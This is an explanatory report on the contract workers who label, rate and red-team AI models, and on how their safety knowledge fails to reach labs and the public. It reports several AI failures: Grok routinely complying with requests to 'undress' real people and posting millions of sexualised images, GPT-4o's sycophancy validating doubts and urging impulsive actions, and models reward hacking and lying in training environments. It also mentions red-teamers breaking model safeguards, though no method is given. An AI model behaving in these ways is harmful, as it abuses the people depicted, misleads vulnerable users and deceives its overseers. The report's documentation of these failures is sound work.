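# What data annotators, raters and red-team contractors know about AI safety, and why it rarely reaches decision-makers

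## Who labels, rates and tests AI models, and what is their work used for?

Data workers label data for AI models, rate the models' answers, write example answers for the models to imitate, or try to make the models misbehave so that the faults can be fixed. A lab (a company that develops AI models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta) usually buys this work from a vendor, which recruits and manages the workers. The vendor may in turn hire through other firms.

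Labs use human judgement to teach a model which answers to prefer, and then to look for the failures that remain. The people who do this work see hundreds of a model's mistakes, often before the public can use it, and they read the instructions a lab uses to try to correct them. In the 2025 study *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity urge policymakers to listen to data workers, arguing that nobody is closer to the production of AI. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Because the survey went out through social media and workers' own networks, it is a better guide to what the work involves than to how common a given experience is.

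### The work itself

An annotator labels text, images, audio or video. Ephantus Kanyugi, who has labelled images in Kenya since 2018, told the news agency AFP about one job in which annotators zoom in on the wounds of dead people in crime-scene photographs and trace their outlines (*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, Dawn, 2025). Training a model to write autopsy reports takes thousands of these pictures. Other annotators mark pedestrians and trees for self-driving cars, or sort violent and pornographic material to train a filter to recognise it.

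Raters compare or score what a system produces, a job that predates chatbots. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the vendor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm and shows him the results side by side. He ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs and by the quality of the pages. Rating a chatbot works in much the same way, except that the rater compares two answers. In *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, Schwartz (2026) writes that Google has thousands of quality raters and, drawing on a report by the news site 404 Media, describes OpenAI's "AI trainers" as their counterpart.

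Some data workers write answers themselves. Labs use these in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers until it produces similar text. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher who joined the vendor GlobalLogic and often graded and rewrote an AI's responses or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. An academic who corrected Google's Gemini model through the same vendor told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that the work was like marking a school essay plagiarised from the internet.

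Red-team contractors attack a model by writing prompts meant to provoke biased, false, toxic or dangerous answers, so that the lab can train the model not to give them. Workers suing Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, said they had to talk to a chatbot about how to poison or murder a person. Scale AI declined to comment on the lawsuits but told AFP that it always warns workers about such topics in advance and that they can stop a task at any time. Red-teamers also include scientists. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, internal and external panels of domain experts and non-experts probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons.

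In practice the jobs overlap. One GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had become skilled at judging answers for accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed the work, but the vendor then changed her tasks without warning. She now does something different each day, and little of it uses what she had learnt.

### From the task screen to the trained model

Suppose a rater opens a task with two chatbot answers to a user who asked whether two particular medicines are safe to take together. The first answer is fluent and reassuring, while the second is clumsier but warns of an interaction. Her guidelines list the qualities to weigh, and she usually has a timer, since most vendors allot an average estimated time to each task. She picks the second answer and moves on.

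In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documentation of six families of models from five companies and outlined the stages that lead up to a rating. The lab's developers first decide what they want the model to be, which in nearly every case amounts to helpful, harmless and truthful. They then decide whether the feedback should be a comparison, an edit or a label. Finally, they or a vendor choose the people who will give it and train them, sometimes thoroughly and sometimes with minimal instructions.

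After a rater submits a choice, the vendor normally checks its quality. A Telus worker described weekly scores on special quality-control tasks. A former worker at Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, said that a reviewer without expertise in business, the worker's own field, marked down his answers on the subject, and that managers discouraged him from appealing. GlobalLogic expects its raters to reach 97% accuracy. All of these checks compare a rating with an answer that somebody already believes is right, so a rater who notices something the guidelines missed can appear to have made a mistake.

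The vendor delivers the ratings to the lab, which may filter them again. Chalkidis lists outliers, over-long responses and breaches of policy as the usual grounds for removal. The lab can use the remaining ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method for using ratings to shape a model's behaviour. RLHF exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

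The lab first trains a separate model, the reward model, on a large collection of comparisons like the one about the medicines. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, and training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The chatbot then answers many new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer that scores well. No human reads most of these answers. The rater's choice therefore influences replies to questions she never saw, and so does any habit she shares with other raters, such as being swayed by confident prose.

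In the standard form of the method, the reward model learns only from the rater's choice. The rater's reason, for example that the other answer could have hurt someone, is lost unless the task has a comment field and somebody at the lab reads the comments. Raters whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed were often frustrated that they could not give more detailed feedback that might have improved the tool.

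Some labs skip the reward model and fine-tune the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Others use ratings as a measurement. According to Android Authority, Google says that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and are useful in aggregate. A rater cannot tell from the screen which of these ways her work will be used.

### Google, GlobalLogic and the staffing firms

The chain of companies behind a rating is easiest to see at Google, because its contractors have talked about it more than most. Google buys rating work for Gemini and other products from GlobalLogic, which is owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Levario joined GlobalLogic in May 2023 as one of its first 25 "super raters", a grade for people who mostly hold a master's degree or a doctorate. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week by that summer, and it brought in staffing agencies when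 this was not enough.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity count at least seven of these agencies, including Digitive and Cynet. A rater may have a contract with Digitive, get her tasks from GlobalLogic, and judge the output of a Google model. She may work beside people GlobalLogic employs directly, who do the same job with better pay and more paid leave. The union and TechEquity raise the possibility that GlobalLogic uses several agencies so that they will bid against one another.

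This arrangement is normal for Google, whose parent, Alphabet, has had more contract staff than employees worldwide since 2018 (Fortune, 2025). When Fraizer asked Google about conditions at GlobalLogic, it answered, "These individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet," and added that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for their working conditions. Whether that is legally correct is contested, but it describes the lines of communication accurately enough, since a Digitive rater who spots a problem in Gemini has two other companies between her and the engineers who could fix it.

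### Experts, rubrics and practice tasks

By 2026 much of the money had moved towards people with professional training. AFP noted that as models improve, labs need more specialised knowledge to judge their answers in mathematics, chemistry or less common languages. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise that rate for attorneys. The vendors that supply such workers include Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes their workers as often being laid-off professionals, writers without enough work, or new holders of advanced degrees who cannot find a job.

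*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese-language article from 凤凰网, describes the work of Katya, a pseudonym she requested because she feared retaliation. She had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of the field. An advertisement from a recruiting firm led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewed her. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told her whose model the work was for, and managers referred only to "the client".

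That list of criteria is called a rubric. In software engineering, a computer can check a model's work automatically because the code either runs or fails, and models have improved there through trial and error. A computer can't check a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy this way, so labs pay professionals to write rubrics. For the question about the medicines, a pharmacist's rubric might give points for naming the interaction and deduct points for an invented dose. Another model, called an AI grader, can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers without a person reading any of them.

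AI graders are one of the ways labs are replacing human ratings. Chalkidis describes labs relying more and more on data generated by models. In one common method, developers write down the principles they want, a model produces answers that follow them, and the lab trains on the contrast between those answers and ones produced without the principles. Fewer people compare answers as a result, though people still choose the principles.

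Labs also need practice tasks for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software. Each practice task, or reinforcement-learning environment, consists of a copy of working software, a job to do in it, and a way of scoring the outcome. In 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in certain uses, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. However, a model can learn to score well without doing the job, which is known as reward hacking. Anthropic's documentation for its 2026 models has a section on reward hacking and lying in training environments.

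So far automation has not shrunk the expert end of the business. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Hundreds of raters at GlobalLogic lost their jobs in the first months of 2025. The line between experts and generalists is blurry, so these changes may not mean that one group is displacing the other. A biologist with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the vendor had recruited specialists but, except for one task, given them the same work as everybody else.

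The change affects what data workers can notice. Someone who writes rubrics may read fewer model answers than a rater, who reads them all day, but she knows what the grader will check and what it will miss.

### How many people do this

Nobody outside the companies has a reliable count, and the published figures measure different things. AFP's figure of millions worldwide includes everyone who labels data for any sort of AI, including self-driving cars. AWU-CWA and TechEquity put the number who train the large general-purpose models at "likely tens of thousands" and say the public data don't allow a more exact figure. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimates that Google alone has as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, though this is an informed guess and she has an interest in the answer. The most reliable figures are for single workplaces.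 GlobalLogic, for example, had about 1,800 raters on Google's work in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May.

Vendors' own claims need care. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid" to train frontier models. But Mercor has also said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week, according to 凤凰网. The company's finances fit the smaller figure far better. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, 茄子 reports, which would be around $400 million for the first half of 2026. Split among five million people, that is about $80 each for six months. The five million are presumably people who have signed up, most of whom get little or no work.

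### What the labs say about their data workers

Anthropic discloses more than most developers about this work, though only in two sentences. They appear under the heading "Crowd workers" in the system card published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Anthropic says it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", meaning rating and red-teaming. The company also commits to using only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces and that follow the wellness standards for crowd workers that it writes into its procurement contracts. The card does not name the platforms or give the number of workers.

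For its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models looked for Anthropic's five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions it gives to each, and the pay, location and protections of the people involved. Anthropic replied that it uses internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. It scored zero on all three questions, although the researchers acknowledged that it had published a significant amount about protections. They also noted that Anthropic had described its instructions in older research papers, but they could not tell whether those instructions were still in use.

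The wording of the system cards has also changed. The 2025 card for Claude 4 listed data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" as part of the training data. The corresponding passage for the 2026 models lists public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, while crowd workers are mentioned in a separate paragraph. This may just be an editing change, since "private datasets" could easily include contractors' work.

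Other labs follow the same pattern. Chalkidis found that the companies he surveyed generally document how raters give their preferences, but say little about how they selected or trained the raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the results. He also found that companies disclose less about human feedback in recent publications than in earlier ones. As a result, most of what the public knows about this workforce comes from the workers, many of whom speak anonymously for fear of retaliation.

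### What counts as safety-relevant knowledge

Safety-relevant knowledge is what a data worker learns about harmful model behaviour, risky training practice or dangerous use that could change a decision about whether to release a model, how to train it or what to warn people about. It counts even if the worker does not recognise its importance or the lab already has it from another source. Much of what data workers learn, such as that a model misplaces commas, has no bearing on safety.

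Red-teaming gives workers the most direct knowledge of harmful model behaviour. A former Outlier worker described tasks with a two-hour limit in which he had to keep probing a model until he "got the AI to break". Whenever he succeeded, he knew a way past that model's safeguards. His account is anonymous and does not identify the model or the method.

Workers see how models are trained because they receive the instructions. Google used to encourage Gemini raters to pass on specialised material if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it. In late 2024, AWU-CWA and TechEquity report, it told them to rate the parts they did understand. In the example of the two medicines, a rater with no medical knowledge would once have handed the task to someone else, but would now rate it for clarity and tone. The union and TechEquity think this could make the product less accurate. Outsiders learnt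 of the new rule from the press. Android Authority reported that Google defended such ratings by saying it wants feedback on a wide range of factors.

The third sort of knowledge is about users, including what they tell a model, who else can read it, and whether any of them are using it to do harm. After Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it offered her another, which seemed to consist of scoring conversations between a chatbot and real people. Many of these people appeared to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. She checked whether the chatbot had followed instructions and struck the right tone. She reported nothing sinister, but a contractor doing the same work would have been among the first to see a user asking for help with a crime.

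## What have raters and labellers seen that bears on safety?

During 2025, data workers at xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the chatbot Grok, read and listened to users asking Grok for sexual material, some of it involving children or real people who had not consented. That winter, Grok published millions of sexualised images. Data workers on Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT have described less dramatic problems, mostly wrong answers, loosened rules and private conversations.

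The evidence is uneven. Some comes from internal documents that reporters have seen, some from several workers who say the same thing, and some of the most quotable claims come from one anonymous person.

### xAI and the "undress" requests

Most of what the public knows about xAI's data workers comes from two newspaper investigations. Business Insider published the first in September 2025. The Washington Post published the fuller one, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, in early 2026, after the scandal. For that article, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and of X, the social network xAI owns, and obtained internal documents. The human data team they describe was part of xAI, so no vendor stood between these workers and the engineers.

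| When | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | xAI asks its human data team to sign a waiver about disturbing material | A copy of the waiver, and two former employees |
| From spring 2025 | Users often ask Grok to "undress" people, and it complies about 90% of the time | One worker's estimate |
| June 2025 | Users complain on X that Grok is undressing women in photographs | Public posts, one with more than 27 million views |
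| By summer 2025 | xAI drops its advice to skip sexual material and lets workers label it | Three people on the old rule, two on the change |
| 21 September 2025 | An investigation describes sexual material in Grok's training | More than 30 workers, 12 of whom had met such material |
| December 2025 | xAI builds Grok's image editor into X | Public |
| 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Grok posts more than 4.4 million images on X | A newspaper's count of public posts |
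| January 2026 | Authorities in several countries open investigations | The authorities |
| 23 November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon sue | The two attorneys general |

In the waiver, xAI warned staff that the job would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" and might cause them psychological stress. Some of them concluded that the company was now willing to produce whatever would attract users. The waiver alone does not prove that, since a careful employer would also want consent before asking anyone to moderate such material. But one manager said that over the next few months the team began receiving sexually charged audio, including conversations between people in Tesla cars and the cars' chatbot, because it was training Grok to take part in such conversations. In a note, human resources told the team to ask job candidates whether they would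 be comfortable with explicit material.

The labelling rule changed at about the same time. xAI had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer 2025, a worker on the image generator said, the company was telling people that they could label AI-made nude images. The old rule made sense because labelled examples can teach a model what the label refers to. But a company that wanted to block nude images would also need people to label some to train a filter. The manager's account is the main reason to doubt that xAI only wanted a better filter.

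The worker on the image generator also supplied the 90% figure, having often seen requests to "undress" somebody since the spring and estimated from experience how often Grok obeyed. It is one anonymous estimate and covers only the requests that this worker saw. If xAI mostly sent workers finished images, the refusals would have been missing and the true rate would have been lower. The practice was publicly known after the complaints of June, but the worker's estimate suggested that Grok complied almost routinely, at a time when an outsider could still have taken the examples on X for occasional lapses.

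#### What workers said before the scandal

Business Insider's report deserves more weight than second-hand retellings might suggest, because it came out three months before the scandal and so can't be put down to hindsight. According to Tangermann's summary in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, twelve current and former workers said they regularly came across sexually explicit material, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material. One said the number of people looking for such material had made them sick. Another had quit over the amount of upsetting material.

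Workers read users' requests for abusive material and also saw stories and images involving minors. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025), another summary of the same report, adds that Grok rarely produced such material. xAI told workers to flag these outputs and isolate them to keep them from influencing later training. The workers therefore had good evidence of heavy demand, but weaker evidence that Grok was meeting it where children were concerned. For adults, the 90% estimate suggests that Grok was meeting it most of the time.

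xAI set up Project Rabbit to improve Grok's spoken conversation. Workers listened to and transcribed users' chats, many of them explicit. One compared the job to eavesdropping because the users did not realise anyone might review what they said. The project had a branch for adult themes and another, called Fluffy, for teaching Grok to talk to children. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*, xAI paused the work in spring 2025, resumed it after giving Grok new chat modes, and ended it in August.

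Tangermann also cites the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation to which companies report such material. It received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, and xAI filed none of them, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported cases. These figures can't show whether xAI reported what the workers flagged, because they cover 2024 and the changes the workers describe date from 2025.

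Musk has called ending child sexual exploitation his "priority #1". He, xAI and X did not respond to The Washington Post's detailed request for comment.

#### Warnings from people who were not data workers

Siddiqui and colleagues also report, citing two people, that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management in meetings and messages that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Unlike the data workers, who saw requests users had already made, the safety teams were predicting what the tools would allow.

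The safety teams had reason to worry because X mainly found images of child abuse by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, and a picture that Grok had just altered would not match any of them. Two people said the teams also struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about Grok's safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation on the subject to its leadership (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). If a court accepts his account, it will show that one engineer's concerns reached at least his supervisors, but not that any concerns from data workers did.

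#### What became public

In December xAI merged its editing tools into X, which let users ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph and post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

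The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. About 65% were sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaling this up to all of Grok's output gives the widely repeated figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children. With only 101 cases in the sample, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted images of people in revealing clothing, such as swimwear, as sexualised. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were generated. This evidence doesn't support that claim, because the true number could be lower and an image can meet the group's definition without meeting the legal one.

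Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X's safety account at first blamed users. It did not apologise for how Grok worked, and it reminded people that they could lose their accounts over illegal prompts. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that xAI would fix the bug if "adversarial hacking" of prompts led to something unexpected. On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, and about a week later it barred requests to Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Those limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

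The change in the labelling rule fits badly with Musk's explanation that a bug was to blame, because a bug is unintended. If the two people who described the change are right, xAI had decided months earlier to allow sexual material in work that had previously excluded it. This suggests that the company loosened its controls on purpose and that its data workers could see some of the results, though it does not prove that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to undress strangers, let alone children.

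Virginia and Oregon have now taken the same question to court by suing SpaceX and X (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The attorneys general argue that Musk's businesses avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). They also allege that its "spicy mode" was built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). A waiver and a labelling instruction are useful evidence for an argument about design because they date from before the harm.

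Workers' testimony could also help the company. In a proposed class action from August 2026, a survivor of child abuse alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive images to train it further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The workers who spoke to Business Insider described an instruction meant to prevent that, but the existence of the instruction doesn't show that everybody followed it or that it caught most of the material.

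### Google's raters and the answers they could not judge

The raters who work on Gemini through GlobalLogic have mostly described errors. The best-documented part of their account is a December 2024 rule against skipping prompts outside their expertise. Rollet (2024), in *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise*, reported on the internal correspondence behind the rule for the technology news site TechCrunch. The old guideline gave coding and mathematics as examples of tasks to skip. Under the new one, raters were to rate what they understood and note that they did not know the field.

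Raters could still skip, but only if the prompt or the answer was missing, or if the content was harmful enough to need a special consent form. One contractor asked in the internal correspondence whether the point of skipping wasn't to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

Google did not deny the change. It said in its defence that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. That is reasonable, because a person who can't check a dose can still see that an answer rambles or ignores half the question. If Google's analysts read the notes, they can exclude those ratings when they measure accuracy.

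Inaccurate ratings can hide safety problems even if, as Google also says, the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. In the example of the two medicines, a rater without medical knowledge will probably give the fluent, wrong answer better marks. If Google uses the ratings only to measure Gemini, that error stays out of the training, but it makes a dangerous answer look good in the measurements, so Google would be less likely to notice the danger.

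One rater has reported seeing false medical advice. A single report can't show how often a model gives such advice or whether any of it reached the public, and raters are employed partly to catch these answers before release. But a rater can only report false advice if she knows it is false, so it matters who reads the answers.

Bansal (2025) collected further accounts, from ten people who worked on Google's AI. The Guardian published them in September 2025, as GlobalLogic was dismissing raters, under the title *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. Several of the ten doubted that the product was safe for its users. One had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though she was no expert, and kept picturing a newly diagnosed patient searching for the subject and finding what she had edited. Another had been a super rater for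 almost two years by the time of the article. In May 2024, the public was astonished when Google's search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza, but this rater said the people working on the model were not very surprised because they had seen plenty of strange answers that were never released.

That last remark could support either side. If raters kept seeing absurd answers that the public never saw, the checks were working most of the time. But it also means that the glue answer was less unusual than it looked to the public, and that the people who could have said so were raters paid by the hour.

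Rachael Sawyer made the most specific claim in The Guardian's article when she said that Gemini was now allowed to give offensive answers that had been unacceptable a year earlier. For example, it had once been forbidden to use racial slurs at all, but since early 2025 it could repeat one that the user had typed first. Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas who gave her name, had joined GlobalLogic in 2024 expecting to write, but ended up checking violent and sexual output from Gemini. She complained that nobody had warned her or asked for her consent, whereas xAI's staff did get a waiver.

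New guidelines that GlobalLogic sent raters in April 2025, which The Guardian has seen, support her account. Under these, Gemini could repeat hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence or lies from the user without committing a safety violation, as long as it did not generate the material itself. Google replied that its policies on hate speech had not changed. Her account and Google's may both be accurate, because a public policy can stay the same while the test that raters apply under it becomes looser. There are good reasons for the looser test, since a model that refuses to repeat a slur can't translate a threatening letter or summarise a harassment complaint that contains one. In December 2024 Google had also added exceptions to its public rules for uses whose benefit outweighs the harm, such as education and art.

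Sawyer could see that the rules on what was acceptable had changed, and roughly when, but not why. A rater who doesn't know the reason for a change may mistake a sensible correction for a collapse of standards, or the reverse. This weakens all testimony about changed instructions, including those at xAI.

### Project Lily and the conversations behind the ratings

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors, under that code name, to read what ordinary people type into ChatGPT. The 404 Media article draws on internal instruction guides, messages from the workers' Slack channels, the rating system, real users' prompts and interviews with one person who works on the prompts. The project's rules are therefore about as certain as leaked material can make them, but the account of what the work is like relies on one person. A week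 later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on further documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people.

A contractor on Project Lily chooses a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. She summarises what she thinks the user wants, then rates and criticises each of several replies generated by ChatGPT. Some users ask ChatGPT to keep what they are writing to itself. The contractor does not see a username, but a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user sometimes appears above the prompt. It can include what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live.

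OpenAI wants the contractors to correct two habits: sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them, and anthropomorphism, which here means that ChatGPT presents itself as though it were a person. OpenAI learnt that such habits can affect safety in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o and began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the new version had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It named mental health and emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns. Families have since claimed in lawsuits that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to several suicides.

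A contractor who marks down a flattering reply is therefore doing safety work, even if her task isn't labelled that way. Under the guide, replies should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so she must decide when warmth towards a lonely or angry user becomes flattery. After a few hundred conversations she will have a good idea of when ChatGPT gets this wrong. The instructions don't show that the problem was still severe in September 2026, however, because a company would have good reason to keep checking for a fault even after mostly fixing it.

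The guide also tells contractors to pass any task "with potential safety concerns" or personal information to someone with more authority. Project Lily exists to improve replies, and OpenAI has a separate, publicly announced process for reviewing the chats of users who seem to be planning to hurt others. The instruction shows that OpenAI still expected its raters to come across dangerous conversations. Of the three companies, only xAI and OpenAI are on record as having told data workers to set worrying content aside, and they did so for different purposes. xAI was worried that bad outputs would contaminate later training, while OpenAI's wording is broad enough to cover a user in danger.

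OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to find and remove personal information before contractors see a conversation. The company concedes that sensitive details can still get through. It warns on its page about the model that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, and that it can remove too little or too much when there is little context. A filter of this kind handles names and telephone numbers better than details that could identify a user only in combination, such as a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job.

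The memory summary is one of the more intrusive things a contractor sees, but it might also help her tell a crime novelist's question about poison from a real threat. Better filtering won't remove this trade-off, because withholding information about the user protects their privacy but makes it harder for her to judge the danger.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after the article came out. She argues that under a 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, OpenAI had to inform people when it collected their data, even if a contractor could not identify them. Two users have since filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were (Law360's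 *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

Other labs also have people review user data. Anthropic confirmed that people review chats from users who have switched the setting on, with account identifiers removed, and Google shows Gemini users a notice that humans review some saved chats. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reported that contractors for Meta told the press they could see users giving its chatbots private information, including their real names. Annotators of footage from Meta's smart glasses have described seeing private scenes as well. Labs routinely show data workers what users believe to be private, and the evidence for this no longer depends on 404 Media's one interview.

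### What an outside tester would miss

People outside a lab can learn a lot by testing a finished model. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tried Grok on its app, its website and X, using test accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17. Testers like these can find out whether a model will do something harmful. If they repeat the request often enough, they can also estimate how often it complies, so in principle an outsider could have checked the xAI worker's 90% for adult images. (For images of children this would be a crime in many places.)

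Testers can measure how often a model complies with a request, but they cannot find out how often real users make it, and the amount of harm depends on both. Suppose one model complies with 90% of "undress" requests but gets only 100 of them a day, while another complies with 5% and gets 100,000. A tester would call the first model far worse, even though it would produce 90 such images a day and the second would produce 5,000. Someone who labels users' real requests has at least a rough idea of how common they are. The former xAI worker was describing this when speaking of how many people were looking for such things.

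Outsiders could count the images Grok made in January 2026 because it was posting them publicly on X. Nobody outside could do the same for Grok's app or for ChatGPT, where conversations are private, so the public depends on the companies or on people who have worked there. Herald Business relays a report by The Information in which two former xAI employees said that more than half of Grok's traffic involved pornographic images, adult role-play and similar content. Testing could not have produced that figure, and nobody outside xAI can check it without the company's logs.

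Changes to raters' instructions are similarly hidden from outside testers. Someone who tested Gemini in 2024 and again in 2025 might have noticed that it had begun to repeat users' slurs, but could not have told whether this was a decision or a side effect of some other change. The remedy depends on which it was. The raters could tell, because they had been given the new guideline. The rule against skipping would have been even harder to detect, because it changed how Google judged Gemini's medical answers and did not necessarily change the answers themselves.

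However, the lab's choice of tasks skews workers' sense of how often something happens, and they can seldom correct for it. A person transcribing adult conversations for Project Rabbit would naturally think that Grok's users talked about little else, yet only 12 of the 30 or more people Business Insider interviewed described explicit material. Contractors on Project Lily choose their own tasks, which introduces a different skew. To estimate a rate from these impressions, somebody would need to know how the lab picked the conversations, which a rater cannot tell from the tasks on her screen.

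## What do red-team contractors learn, and who receives it?

Red-team contractors provoke a model's failures instead of waiting for them to appear, as raters must. A contractor knows what he typed, how many attempts it took and how much the model revealed, so he can both report a fault and explain how to reproduce it. How much of this reaches the lab depends on what the task lets him record and what he is paid for.

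### Crowd workers, vendor staff and invited experts

Labs buy adversarial testing from people in very different positions. Some are crowd workers who pick up short tasks on an open marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes in detail how Anthropic used such workers.

Vendor staff spend longer on safety projects that labs order from companies like Outlier. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on reporters' interviews with more than 50 contractors at Outlier and its competitors. *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026), a job advertisement from the vendor Claru, gives the terms of one part-time post.

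Invited experts examine a model before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how outside testers worked on that model in phases. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) says that some red-teamers have to keep the faults they find confidential.

| | Crowd workers | Vendor staff | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A chat window, with no word on which model is behind it | The vendor's platform, often with a code name for the client | Early versions of the model, in phases |
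| Pay | $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations in 2022 | $35 to $45 an hour in one advertisement; nothing for some tasks that run out of time | OpenAI calls fair pay important |
| Contract | Terms for each task | Freelance or part-time, usually with an NDA | Usually for a specific project |
| Publication | Up to the lab; Anthropic released the conversations | Outlier forbids workers to discuss the job | Up to the lab, which may require secrecy |
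| Source | Ganguli and colleagues | AlgorithmWatch and Claru | OpenAI and Pendse and colleagues |

Pay varies widely even within one vendor. Outlier advertises up to $100 an hour to people with at least four years in penetration testing or similar security work, although their job is to correct a model's reasoning rather than attack the model.

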